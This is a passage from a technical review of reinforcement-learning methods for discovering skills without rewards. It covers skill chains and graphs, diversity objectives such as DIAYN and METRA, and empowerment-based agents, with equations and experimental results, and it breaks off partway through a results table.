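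The 2021 work on robust chains applied this idea with two classifiers per option. The optimistic one, trained on successes and failures, determined where the agent could start the option. The pessimistic one drew a tighter boundary around known successes, and the region inside it was the subgoal for the preceding option. Bagaria and colleagues also gave the options goal-conditioned policies, so an option could aim for a different state when its target region moved, and used a learned model of the robot's movements to choose actions. Each change made the chains more reliable. The resulting agent needed at most a fifth as much experience as deep skill chaining, which had some success in a U-shaped maze but none in two harder ones.

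Reliable chains were not always efficient. When the robot chose subgoals only for reliability, it sometimes picked a state on the far side of the goal and overshot. Choosing subgoals by the value of the whole remaining route produced more direct paths.

### Chains that do not need a given goal

Like option-critic, skill chaining struggles when rewards are rare. The agent cannot train its first option until it has reached the goal, and Murphy points out that it must do so without help from other options. Bagaria and Konidaris acknowledged this limitation in 2020. In Ant-Maze, they started the robot at random places throughout the maze for the first 30 episodes, so that some attempts began near the goal. Every method in the comparison received this help, but it would not be available to a robot in a real building.

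A chain of options can start from something other than the task's goal. Konidaris and Barto had already suggested using novel events as targets. In *Skill Discovery for Exploration and Planning using Deep Skill Graphs*, Bagaria, Senthil and Konidaris (2021) developed this into a method in which the agent chooses its own targets and connects them in a network. Each node is either a target region or an option, and an edge means the agent can go from one to the other.

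To expand the graph, the agent picks a random state and finds the node nearest to it. It travels to that node using options it already has, then moves a fixed number of steps towards the random state. The state where it stops becomes a new target. Large unexplored areas contain more of the random states, so the graph tends to grow towards them. The new target cannot be inside a wall, even if the random state is, because the agent has already reached it.

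In other episodes, the agent looks for parts of the graph that it cannot yet travel between and builds a skill chain to join them. It adds an edge between two options only if every recorded end state of the first lies in the initiation set of the second. When somebody later gives it a goal, it plans a route through the graph. If the goal lies outside the graph, it goes to the nearest node and learns a new chain from there.

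The tests used the four-legged robot in an open area and three mazes. The agent practised without a task for 1,000 to 2,000 episodes, always starting from the same corner, and then attempted 20 random pairs of starts and goals, 50 times each. Deep skill graphs did about as well as HAC and DADS, a method that learns a diverse set of skills, in the open area, and clearly better in the mazes. HAC's manager often set subgoals inside walls, which the worker could not reach. The graph agent mostly failed when a wall separated the goal from the nearest node, because its reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal led it into the wall.

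The method needed a way to sample valid states and measure the distance between them, which is hard when the agent sees only images. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World* (Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. The agent chooses a node from which it expects to find new states or reward, plans a route there, and explores. If the most novel state it encounters is unusual enough, that state becomes the target of a new option.

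The weight of each edge is the estimated probability that one run of an option will get the agent from the first node to the second. Planning uses an optimistic version of this probability,

w⁺ = v + c/√(N + 1)

where v is the current estimate, N is the number of attempts and c sets the strength of the optimism. With c = 0.5, an untried connection with v = 0.2 counts as 0.7, so the agent has a reason to practise it. If v is still 0.2 after 24 attempts, it counts as only 0.3. When the agent considers adding an edge on the basis of its value estimates, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead. It also adds an edge whenever it has seen itself get from one node to the other within an option's time limit.

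The new agent learned faster than a standard deep reinforcement learner and a novelty-seeking agent on image-based grid puzzles, a taxi task and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In Sokoban, it first reached the solution by using planning to get to a state with two of the three boxes in place, then exploring from there. On a grid task with a locked door, it failed with planning turned off, even though it still had novelty-seeking exploration and hindsight relabelling.

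The agent also trained on an image-based version of Pinball and was then given 10,000 goals it had not trained on. It did better than an agent that relied on hindsight relabelling. That second agent had explored less of the table and could not reach distant goals.

The agent no longer needs the task's goal to build these graphs. Their targets come from random sampling in the 2021 method and mostly from novelty in the 2025 method, and composability determines only how the agent connects them. The 2025 options also try to set every state variable at once, which becomes a bigger drawback as environments gain more objects.

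### Goals without a finish line

A chain needs goals that are either met or not met, such as "the cup is on the desk". "Run as fast as possible" does not work because no speed counts as success, so there is no probability of success to learn. A designer could replace it with "run faster than three metres per second", but would have to choose the number, and the option would get no credit for going any faster. Bagaria and Konidaris noted that option-critic has the advantage in tasks with continuing rewards. In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues still listed tasks without clear goals as an open direction for this family of methods.

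### A partial test of plausibility

Because it uses the initiation set, composability provides evidence about whether a subgoal is reachable, which a pure measure of desirability does not. If V(s) is accurate and above the threshold, the agent has a policy that can achieve the subgoal from s. A low value is weaker evidence that the subgoal is unreachable, because a better policy might succeed. The estimate is also local, covering one option from particular states, whereas a global test would determine whether the agent can achieve the goal from anywhere at all.

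Even this local test can fail if the agent chooses its subgoals carelessly. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues let a new option start in any state until it has succeeded five times. If the subgoal is impossible, such as being in London and Paris at once, the option never succeeds and its initiation set continues to include every state. Skill chains avoid this mainly because the agent builds them backwards from states it has already reached.

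## Diversity: behaviours that can be told apart

An agent can also learn skills without a target state or a task reward, by making its behaviours differ from one another. All the skills share one policy, π(a | s, z), and differ only in the code z. Training favours skills that an observer could tell apart by watching where the agent goes. A skill is whatever the agent does when it receives a particular code, so it can't be impossible, unlike a goal such as being in London and Paris at once. But skills can be easy to tell apart without visiting many states or helping with any task.

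### How DIAYN rewards recognisable skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, which later researchers commonly use as a point of comparison. Its objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z).

The first term is the mutual information between the state S and the code Z. It is high when each skill visits its own set of states. The second is the entropy of the agent's actions, given the state and the code. It is high when each skill acts as randomly as it can.

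The mutual information is equal to the average

I(S; Z) = E[log₂ p(z | s) − log₂ p(z)]

over the codes the agent uses and the states it visits. Here p(z) is the probability of choosing code z, and p(z | s) is the probability that the agent was using z, given that an observer saw it in state s. The agent cannot calculate p(z | s) exactly, because that would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. It therefore trains a neural network, the discriminator, to predict the code from the state. Replacing p(z | s) with the discriminator's estimate q(z | s) gives a lower bound:

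I(S; Z) ≥ E[log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)].

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the discriminator's estimates are exactly right. In the earlier example of two skills that each end in their own room 90% of the time, the mutual information was about 0.53 bits. If the discriminator gives the more likely skill a probability of only 70% in each room, the bound is about 0.36 bits, so a poor discriminator makes the skills look less distinct than they are.

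The quantity inside the average becomes the agent's reward at each step:

r(s, z) = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z).

Eysenbach and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws a code at random, with all codes equally likely, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. It acts according to π(a | s, z) and calculates its reward from the probability that the discriminator gives to the code in use.
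3. It updates the policy to earn more of this reward, with a small bonus for random actions.
4. It trains the discriminator to predict the code from the states it has visited.

The policy and the discriminator improve together, since both do better when the skills are easier to identify.

Eysenbach and colleagues kept the probabilities of the codes fixed. Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method, learns them, so the most distinctive skills are sampled more often and the others get little practice. In a comparison with 50 skills, learning the probabilities cut the effective number of skills about tenfold. The discriminator receives only states, not actions, because an observer can't tell how hard a robot is squeezing a cup if the cup doesn't move.

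Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping task, where learners trained on the task's own reward typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. A four-legged robot did less well on its standard task, which rewards running straight ahead, because it mostly walked in arcs.

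The skills could also be combined. The runner learned to clear hurdles using a high-level policy that chose a skill every 10 steps, and the four-legged robot moved through five waypoints using one that chose every 100 steps. Both policies did better than three learners without skills, one of which had an exploration bonus. Starting from the best skill also sped up learning on each robot's standard task, although the comparison excluded the experience used to find the skills.

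### Why the agent stays close to home

Suppose the coffee robot has four skills, each with probability 1/4, so that log₂ p(z) = −2. Its reward then depends only on how well the discriminator recognises the skill:

| Where the robot is | q(z \| s) | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| In its own room, with one room per skill | 1 | 2 |
| On its own kitchen tile, with four neighbouring tiles for the four skills | 1 | 2 |
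| In an unfamiliar state, where all skills seem equally likely | 1/4 | 0 |
| On a tile that the discriminator links to another skill | 0.01 | −4.6 |

Skills on neighbouring tiles earn as much as skills in separate rooms, because the reward does not depend on distance. A robot that stays on its own tile for 100 steps earns 200 bits. It has no reason to leave, because it would lose 40 bits if it spent 20 of those steps crossing unfamiliar states, and it can earn at most the same 2 bits per step once it arrives.

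The bonus for random actions pushes the skills apart a little, because a robot that moves randomly will stray onto tiles used by other skills unless there is some space between them. In a two-dimensional test, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a larger bonus made the skills visit a wider range of states, but that too large a bonus made them hard to distinguish. They also calculated that on a square grid, two skills that each wander over half of the cells come close to the best possible score. Good solutions can therefore cover many states, but the agent still has to find them, and it gets no reward for exploring unfamiliar states along the way.

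*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for any number of skills N. A skill can earn up to log N in a familiar state, but earns 0 in a new state if the discriminator assigns all skills equal probability there. Real networks don't necessarily do this. In one maze, the discriminator divided the first room among the skills and extended that division into areas the agent had never visited. A skill could then earn close to the full reward in a new area, but no more than it already earned in the first room.

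They tested two kinds of mutual-information method, one a close relative of DIAYN, in mazes where the agent knew its position but could not see the walls. Each agent learned 10 skills, for which the highest reward is about 3.3 bits per step, and had 50 steps per episode. In the hardest maze, a 10 × 10 square with narrow openings between rooms, both methods mostly divided up the starting room and did not reach states beyond those an untrained, random policy already reached.

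In a simpler 5 × 5 maze, neither method found skills that reached the right side. The skills each method found also depended heavily on where the agent started. In a corridor 12 units long, moving the start from the centre to the left end produced completely different skills, although the agent could still reach every position.

Campos and colleagues proposed separating exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL, first collects states from across the environment. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, to assign a code to each region, and trains a policy to reach each code's region. The policy's reward is log q(s | z), which is highest at the centre of the region for code z. This reward stays fixed while the policy learns, so the agent cannot raise its score by staying in familiar states.

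EDL's skills covered the whole 5 × 5 maze using states the agent had collected itself. In the 10 × 10 maze, the exploration stage failed. The skills covered that maze only when the researchers supplied states sampled from all of it and used a special training technique to stop the policy from getting stuck. EDL therefore still depends on good exploration, which novelty bonuses and related methods try to provide.

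### Skills with predictable effects

DADS, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks at what a skill does next instead of where it is. It maximises the mutual information between the code and the next state, given the current state. To do this, it trains a model q(s′ | s, z) that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and the code. The reward is

r = log₂ q(s′ | s, z) − log₂ [average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) over randomly drawn codes zᵢ].

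The first term is high when the skill has a predictable effect, and the second keeps the total low if other skills would have had the same effect. Suppose one skill moves the coffee robot one tile north with probability 0.8, and the other three never do. The average probability over the four skills is 0.2, so the reward for moving north is log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits.

An agent can also use the model to plan a sequence of skills, because the model predicts the effect of each one. According to Campos and colleagues, DADS tends to find ways of walking in different directions when the state includes the robot's position. But the reward still cannot exceed log N. In the mazes, the second method that stayed in the first room was a version of DADS without the planning model.

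### From telling skills apart to moving them apart

Mutual information depends on how well the observer can identify a skill, not on how far apart the skills are. If someone doubled every distance in the flat, the mutual information would stay the same. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces it with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which takes distance into account. This compares how states and codes occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated, and measures how far probability would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. The measure is larger when different codes lead to states that are further apart.

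This requires a definition of distance. LSD, a 2022 method from Park and others, uses the straight-line distance between states. That works well when the state lists a robot's position and joint angles, but poorly with camera images. Switching on a lamp changes almost every pixel, while driving down a plain corridor may change very few. METRA uses temporal distance, the fewest steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This distance does not depend on how the state is represented.

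METRA trains a network φ that maps each state to a point in a low-dimensional space. A code z is now a direction in that space. The objective is to maximise

E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z]

subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart. The dot product measures how far a step takes the agent in the direction z. Over an episode the terms add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, the total distance travelled in that direction. Without the constraint, φ could inflate this total by stretching the map. With it, two points on the map can be no further apart than the number of steps between the states they represent.

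Suppose z points east on a two-dimensional map. A step that moves the robot by (0.8, 0.6) earns 0.8, a full step west earns −1, and standing still earns nothing. Walking to a neighbouring tile and staying there earns at most 1 in total, while travelling 30 steps away can earn up to 30. DIAYN would give the same reward for staying in either place once the discriminator had learned to recognise that place.

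The map has few dimensions, so training favours the ways of moving that take the agent furthest. For a walking robot, that usually means moving across the ground rather than just moving its legs, because it can get from any pose to any other in a few steps.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Two received numerical states, and three received only 64 × 64 colour images. METRA covered the most ground in most of the tests. It was the only method that taught the image-based four-legged robot and humanoid to travel in various directions, although coloured floors made it easier to tell where those robots were. Methods that only seek new states failed to explore fully even with a four-legged robot whose state had only 29 numbers, because the robot can keep trying new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

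METRA can also aim for a particular state g without further training. The agent calculates φ(g) − φ(s), the direction from its current state to the goal on the map, and uses it as the code. METRA did best on all five goal-reaching tasks in the comparison. However, the formula doesn't test whether a goal is plausible, so it returns a direction for any image, even one of something that can't happen.

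Distances on METRA's map are the same in both directions, but a real journey may take more steps one way than the other. The coffee robot can knock a cup off the desk in one step, while putting it back might take a hundred. The map must place these two states within one unit of each other, so the agent gets little credit for putting the cup back. Park and colleagues also tested METRA only on movement and manipulation, not, for example, on Atari games.

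### Does distance explain METRA's success?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's performance after all. They point out that METRA's objective limits the distance on the map between every pair of neighbouring states, but the program uses a single penalty that constrains only the average. After 20 million steps with the four-legged robot, the average squared distance was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but some distances exceeded the limit.

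With this weaker constraint, training the map is approximately contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match each movement with the code that produced it and to separate it from other codes. This maximises a lower bound on mutual information. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's map-training objective with a contrastive one, the four-legged robot covered as much ground as before.

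The policy's reward is a different matter. The full lower bound for a movement d = φ(s′) − φ(s) is

d · z − log E[exp(d · z′)],

where the average is over random codes z′. METRA rewards the policy with the first term alone. The term it leaves out subtracts more for longer movements, whatever their direction, so it discourages the agent from travelling far. When Zheng and colleagues put that term back into their own method's reward, the agent failed to discover skills.

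The method, contrastive successor features, learns the map by contrastive learning and keeps METRA's reward. It also trains a network to predict the total future movement on the map as a vector. The dot product of this vector with z is the skill's value, so the agent doesn't need to learn that value separately. Over 10 runs on each of six tasks, the method roughly matched METRA, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

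These experiments count against the Wasserstein explanation, but they don't support a return to DIAYN's reward. The successful policies did not maximise mutual information alone, and performance collapsed when Zheng and colleagues replaced the dot product of movement and code with other ways of scoring a match. A reward for movement in a chosen direction seems essential under either explanation.

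### What distinct skills guarantee for later tasks

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well skills learned without a reward prepare an agent for a task it has not seen. They described each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. With three states, every policy is a point in a triangle. In general, the points that policies can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies is at a corner.

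They proved that skills that maximise mutual information are always at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. But there are usually far too few of them to cover every task. Apart from some special cases, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and four actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes would only produce duplicates. An agent that handles a new task by picking its best existing skill will therefore often do worse than it could.

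The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Let ρ_z be the distribution of states that skill z visits, and ρ the average of these distributions across the skills. Maximising mutual information is equivalent to choosing ρ to minimise its distance from the furthest achievable policy:

max I(S; Z) = min over ρ of [max over z of D(ρ_z ‖ ρ)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A town faces a similar problem when it chooses a site for a fire station so that the most distant house is as close as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this average is the best starting point if an adversary chooses the task. "Best" means that it minimises the worst-case sum of two costs, the reward the agent still misses after adapting and the divergence between its new state distribution and the old one.

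The guarantee assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution of states directly and exactly. A real agent adjusts the weights of a network, and must first explore to find out how those weights affect where it goes. The theorem also assumes that the skills maximise mutual information over all achievable policies, with no limit on the number of codes. The agents in the mazes were far from meeting that condition, since with only 10 codes an agent can reach the maximum of 3.3 bits without leaving the first room.

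### Steering towards useful differences

A more complex robot has more ways to vary its behaviour without doing anything useful. The coffee robot, for example, could learn eight perfectly recognisable skills by holding its gripper at eight different heights. METRA would reward longer journeys, but it would not reward a trip to the study more than an equally long trip to the broom cupboard.

A designer can help by restricting the discriminator's input. In the waypoint task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the position of the four-legged robot's centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the robot went, and the high-level policy did better. This kind of restriction can't express a preference for some places over others, but EDL lets the designer do so by choosing which states to cover. When Campos and colleagues supplied states from only the right-hand side of a tree-shaped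 maze, all the agent's skills went to that side.

Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, lets the user decide what counts as a difference by choosing a function that rates the similarity of two skills from 0 to 1. The program puts the ratings for all n skills in a table K, computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, and calculates the Vendi Score,

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is the effective number of different skills. It is 2 for two skills with a similarity of 0 and 1 for two identical skills. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38.

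The score can evaluate skills from any method. With a similarity function based on overlap, eight untrained skills scored 2.65, and eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.62. VendiRL also uses the score as the agent's reward. In a two-dimensional square, one similarity function produced skills that headed in different directions, and another produced skills that spread out by different amounts. Lintunen's demonstrations show that the choice of function shapes the skills, but they do not measure whether the skills help with later tasks. The user also has to know in advance which differences will matter.

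People may find it easier to recognise a useful behaviour than to define one. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) collect labels during training. A person watches a short clip and either names the behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent gets an extra reward for behaviour that fits a relevant category. The method divides the codes equally among the categories so that the agent can't use them all for the easiest one. It also keeps separate rewards for diversity and exploration.

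Earlier methods asked people which of two clips they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues proved that as the number of categories grows, the chance that such a comparison is informative about a relevant category shrinks in proportion, while the chance that a label is informative does not. In benchmark tests with simulated robots, their method consistently outperformed five others, including one that used human preferences, before and after further training on the tasks. A program supplied the labels, so these experiments don't show how well the method handles human mistakes or disagreements.

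Competitive games can also guide skill discovery. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots to play sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing against earlier versions of themselves. A high-level policy chose one of five or six skills every 10 steps and was rewarded only for playing well. A low-level policy carried out the skills and received the game's reward plus a DIAYN-style reward for making them recognisable to a discriminator. Both the low-level policy and the discriminator received information only about the robot's own body, so that each skill would stay much the same whatever the opponent was doing.

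After training, a person can take over from the high-level policy and choose skills by pressing a key for each one. People steered a robot through a maze and pushed a cube this way, though neither task was part of its training. In sumo, four people each played five games against the trained agent and together won two of the 20. This shows that the agent plays well, but not that its skills are better than those from other methods.

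Rho and colleagues used games with a task reward, which diversity methods were meant to do without. Self-play makes that reward easier to find than the coffee robot's first delivery, because an untrained agent starts against an opponent no better than itself. But a designer still has to think of a game in which winning requires skills that will be useful later.

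## Empowerment: places from which the agent can do many things

How many distinct skills an agent can learn depends partly on where it starts. The coffee robot could learn a different skill for each room if it started in a hall with four open doors, but almost nothing if it started in a locked cupboard. Empowerment is a score for states that is high where the agent can choose among many outcomes and reliably get the one it chooses.

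Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed empowerment as a general guide for agents with no specific goal. They gave the example of the board game Othello, where players improved their strategy once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves available to them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction with the same title, observed that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

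### Control in bits

The definition comes from telecommunications, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message and what it senses afterwards as the signal that arrives. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is an action or a fixed sequence of actions, S′ is the state the agent then senses, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. Because of the maximum, the score describes what the agent could do from s, whatever it actually does there.

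If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Take a grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and in which moving into a wall has no effect:

| Position | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 cells | 2.32 bits | 13 cells | 3.70 bits |
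| In a corner | 3 cells | 1.58 bits | 6 cells | 2.58 bits |

The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. Three of the five actions leave the agent where it is, so choosing all five equally often gives only 1.37 bits. The agent gets the full 1.58 bits by making the three outcomes equally likely.

Random variation in outcomes does not increase empowerment. Suppose the robot enters a lift that serves eight floors. If each button works, the robot has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If every button sends the lift to a random floor, the robot still ends up on all eight floors equally often, but its choice of button has no effect, so its empowerment is 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes the effects of intentional control from variety due to chance.

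The score also depends on the number of steps. With one step, an agent in a cell with walls just beyond its reach scores as highly as an agent in an open field. With five steps, the scores in a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells, and the highest-scoring cells are near the junctions of several routes. With 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same score and the agent would have no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

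Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another early experiment, a box stood in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment was highest near the box, because there the agent could control the box's final position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same in every cell. A box that could not be moved lowered empowerment in the cells around it by blocking the agent's way.

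### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to calculate channel capacity. It starts with all action sequences equally likely. It then compares each sequence's outcomes with the average over all sequences and raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from that average, repeating these two steps until the probabilities settle. In the corner of the grid, one round is enough. Each of the three actions that leave the agent in place drops in probability from 1/5 to 1/9, and each of the two that move it rises to 1/3.

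For N actions, K steps and S states, the computation grows in proportion to N^K × S². With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but about 95 trillion of 20 steps. If each state is a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels, S can be as large as 2⁴⁰⁰. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome, which an agent in an unfamiliar building does not know.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the calculation with neural networks that learn from experience. Their method, later known as VIM, uses the same kind of lower bound as DIAYN's discriminator, with action sequences in place of skill codes:

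1. A source network proposes a sequence of actions, and the agent records the states before and after the sequence.
2. A decoder network learns to work out the sequence from those two states.
3. The source learns to favour sequences that the decoder can identify, since these have distinctive results.
4. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of each state, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure each time it needs a score.

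The agent then takes whichever action it expects to lead to the state with the highest score. It uses the long sequences only to calculate scores, and can choose again after every step.

On grids small enough for an exact calculation, the method found the same best places as that calculation: the centre of a room, the centre of a cross, and a spot near both doors in a two-room layout. The agent also behaved sensibly in some small worlds with moving parts, where it used a five-step horizon and got no reward for opening doors or staying alive. In one, the highest scores were near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In another, the agent built a wall to stop lava that would have engulfed the maze.

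### Choosing actions with eyes open

VIM scores a state by what the agent could achieve with an open-loop sequence of actions, which it chooses in advance and carries out blindly. An ordinary policy is closed-loop, because it chooses each action after seeing the current state. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can be very large in a noisy world. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid in which half the cells allowed only horizontal moves and the other half only vertical ones, in a chessboard pattern. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap that was hard to leave. Correct moves sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence of actions soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. The open-loop measure, which considers only such fixed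 sequences, therefore rated a narrow corridor beside the grid as the best place to be. An agent that observed its position as it moved could cross the grid safely and had far more options there.

Variational Intrinsic Control, or VIC, therefore measures empowerment over options. The agent draws an option Ω, follows it from state s₀ until it ends in state s_f, and receives the reward

r = log q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log p(Ω | s₀).

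Here p is the probability of choosing the option, and q is a network's estimate of the probability that this option led from s₀ to s_f. DIAYN later used a similar reward at every step, without the starting state. In VIC, the average reward from s₀ estimates the empowerment of s₀, so the agent learns options and scores its starting states at the same time.

Gregor and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop agents on grids where random pushes disturbed their movement. They converted the empowerment estimates into the approximate number of cells each agent could reliably reach:

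| Grid | Steps per option | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These results came from a second version of VIC, which has no list of options. It treats each action as a choice and trains a network to infer that choice from the final observation. The first version worked on small grids but failed with neural networks unless the researchers held the reward fixed for periods while the policy learned. It also discouraged exploration, for the same reason as DIAYN. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that a preset number of options limits the empowerment the agent can find, just as the number of codes limits DIAYN's reward.

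The second version also did well at ignoring variety that the agent could not control. In one test, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, while the environment picked a random picture of each digit. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states.

Measuring empowerment over options still takes a great deal of experience. To find the best set of skills for a state, an agent has to try many candidate sets there, then repeat the process in other states. Several methods therefore assume a simulator that can predict the result of any action. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the simulator with a model that predicts only a compressed summary of the outcome. Its objective rewards skills with different predicted summaries, and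 subtracts a penalty when those summaries do not match the states the agent reaches. Without the penalty, two ways of walking to the same desk could count as two skills. In tests, the method learned about as many skills as the leading method that uses a simulator, including in settings with random and complex observations. The paper did not train agents to seek out the states with the highest empowerment scores.

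### Scoring skills and scoring states

Researchers often use "empowerment" for both a good set of skills and a good place to use them. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, keep the two apart. For skills π that begin in state s₀, they define

effective empowerment: E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

potential empowerment: E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀).

Z is the skill code, and S₊ is the state at a random later time, on average 100 steps ahead when γ = 0.99. Effective empowerment measures how distinct the results of a particular set of skills are, as diversity methods do. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills can achieve, so it depends only on the state.

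Suppose the coffee robot has four skills, one for each room off the hall. In the hall, the skills lead to four different places, so the robot's effective empowerment is 2 bits. In the locked cupboard, they all leave the robot where it is, so its effective empowerment is 0. If the robot has not yet learned to use doors, its effective empowerment in the hall may also be close to 0, but the hall's potential empowerment is still at least 2 bits.

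Maximising the two measures leads to different behaviour, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), by Ji, Levine and colleagues, illustrates with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker maximising potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one maximising effective empowerment has to set off down the trails.

Potential empowerment measures what the agent could do from a state, but not whether the agent can reach that state. For example, a locked workshop full of tools would have a high score even if the robot had no way of opening the door. A state with high empowerment may therefore not be a plausible goal.

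### One policy to gain options and another to use them

The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, called SEE, learns a separate policy for each kind of empowerment. The potential policy looks for good places, and the skill policy learns what to do there. Each training episode has two stages:

1. The agent follows the potential policy for 100 steps. Its reward at each step is the estimated empowerment of the state it is in.
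2. The agent draws a random skill code and follows the skill policy for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in a survival game. A classifier learns to identify the code from the state where the skill began and a state the agent reached later.

The skill policy's reward comes from the classifier's output. To score a state, the agent estimates the reward it would earn from there, averaged over eight random skills. In theory, this average is a lower bound on potential empowerment, because a better set of skills might do more from the same state. Early in training, the agent can therefore wrongly conclude that little is possible from a state where it only lacks skills.

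The two stages make the agent practise its skills in the places it is learning to prefer. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes that both began at the usual starting point, the potential policy no longer found good places reliably.

SEE builds on contrastive successor features, whose reward leaves out a term that discourages travelling far. But SEE's score is a valid lower bound only with that term. SEE therefore omits the term for the first 30% of training, gradually introduces it over the next 50%, and uses it in full for the last 20%.

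### Results in a survival game

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The agent received 1,345 numbers describing what it could see and what it had, and could choose among 17 actions. It received no reward from the game.

After a billion steps, the agent completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best published result for an agent driven only by an exploration reward was about 5.5 with the same number of steps. In a typical episode, the agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a sword during the first stage, then used different skills to mine stone, plant a sapling or build a furnace. Early in training, it learned to surround itself with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent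 rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

The comparison with the earlier result is not quite even because SEE took extra simulated steps to train its classifier. It copied game states and tried extra skills from them, which added 0.9 steps for every step in the official count. A robot in a real building couldn't do this because it can't copy its situation.

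Measuring empowerment also conflicted with making progress in the game. When Ji and colleagues trained the agent entirely without the term that discourages travelling far, it completed more than nine achievements, but its scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. When they included the term from the beginning, the agent completed far fewer. Some of SEE's success therefore comes from a reward that encourages exploration, which empowerment alone does not do.

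### Results with simulated robots

In the other tests, a four-legged robot shared a closed arena with a ball, and a gripper was placed beside three cubes in BuilderBench, a set of building tasks. Ji and colleagues compared SEE with VIM and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a simplified model of the environment in which empowerment is easy to calculate. VIM and LatentGCE both score states by open-loop action sequences.

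| Task | What counts as an outcome | Where SEE went | What the earlier methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 state variables | The centre of the arena | Barely moved |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | The ball | VIM mostly stayed still; LatentGCE reached the ball inconsistently |
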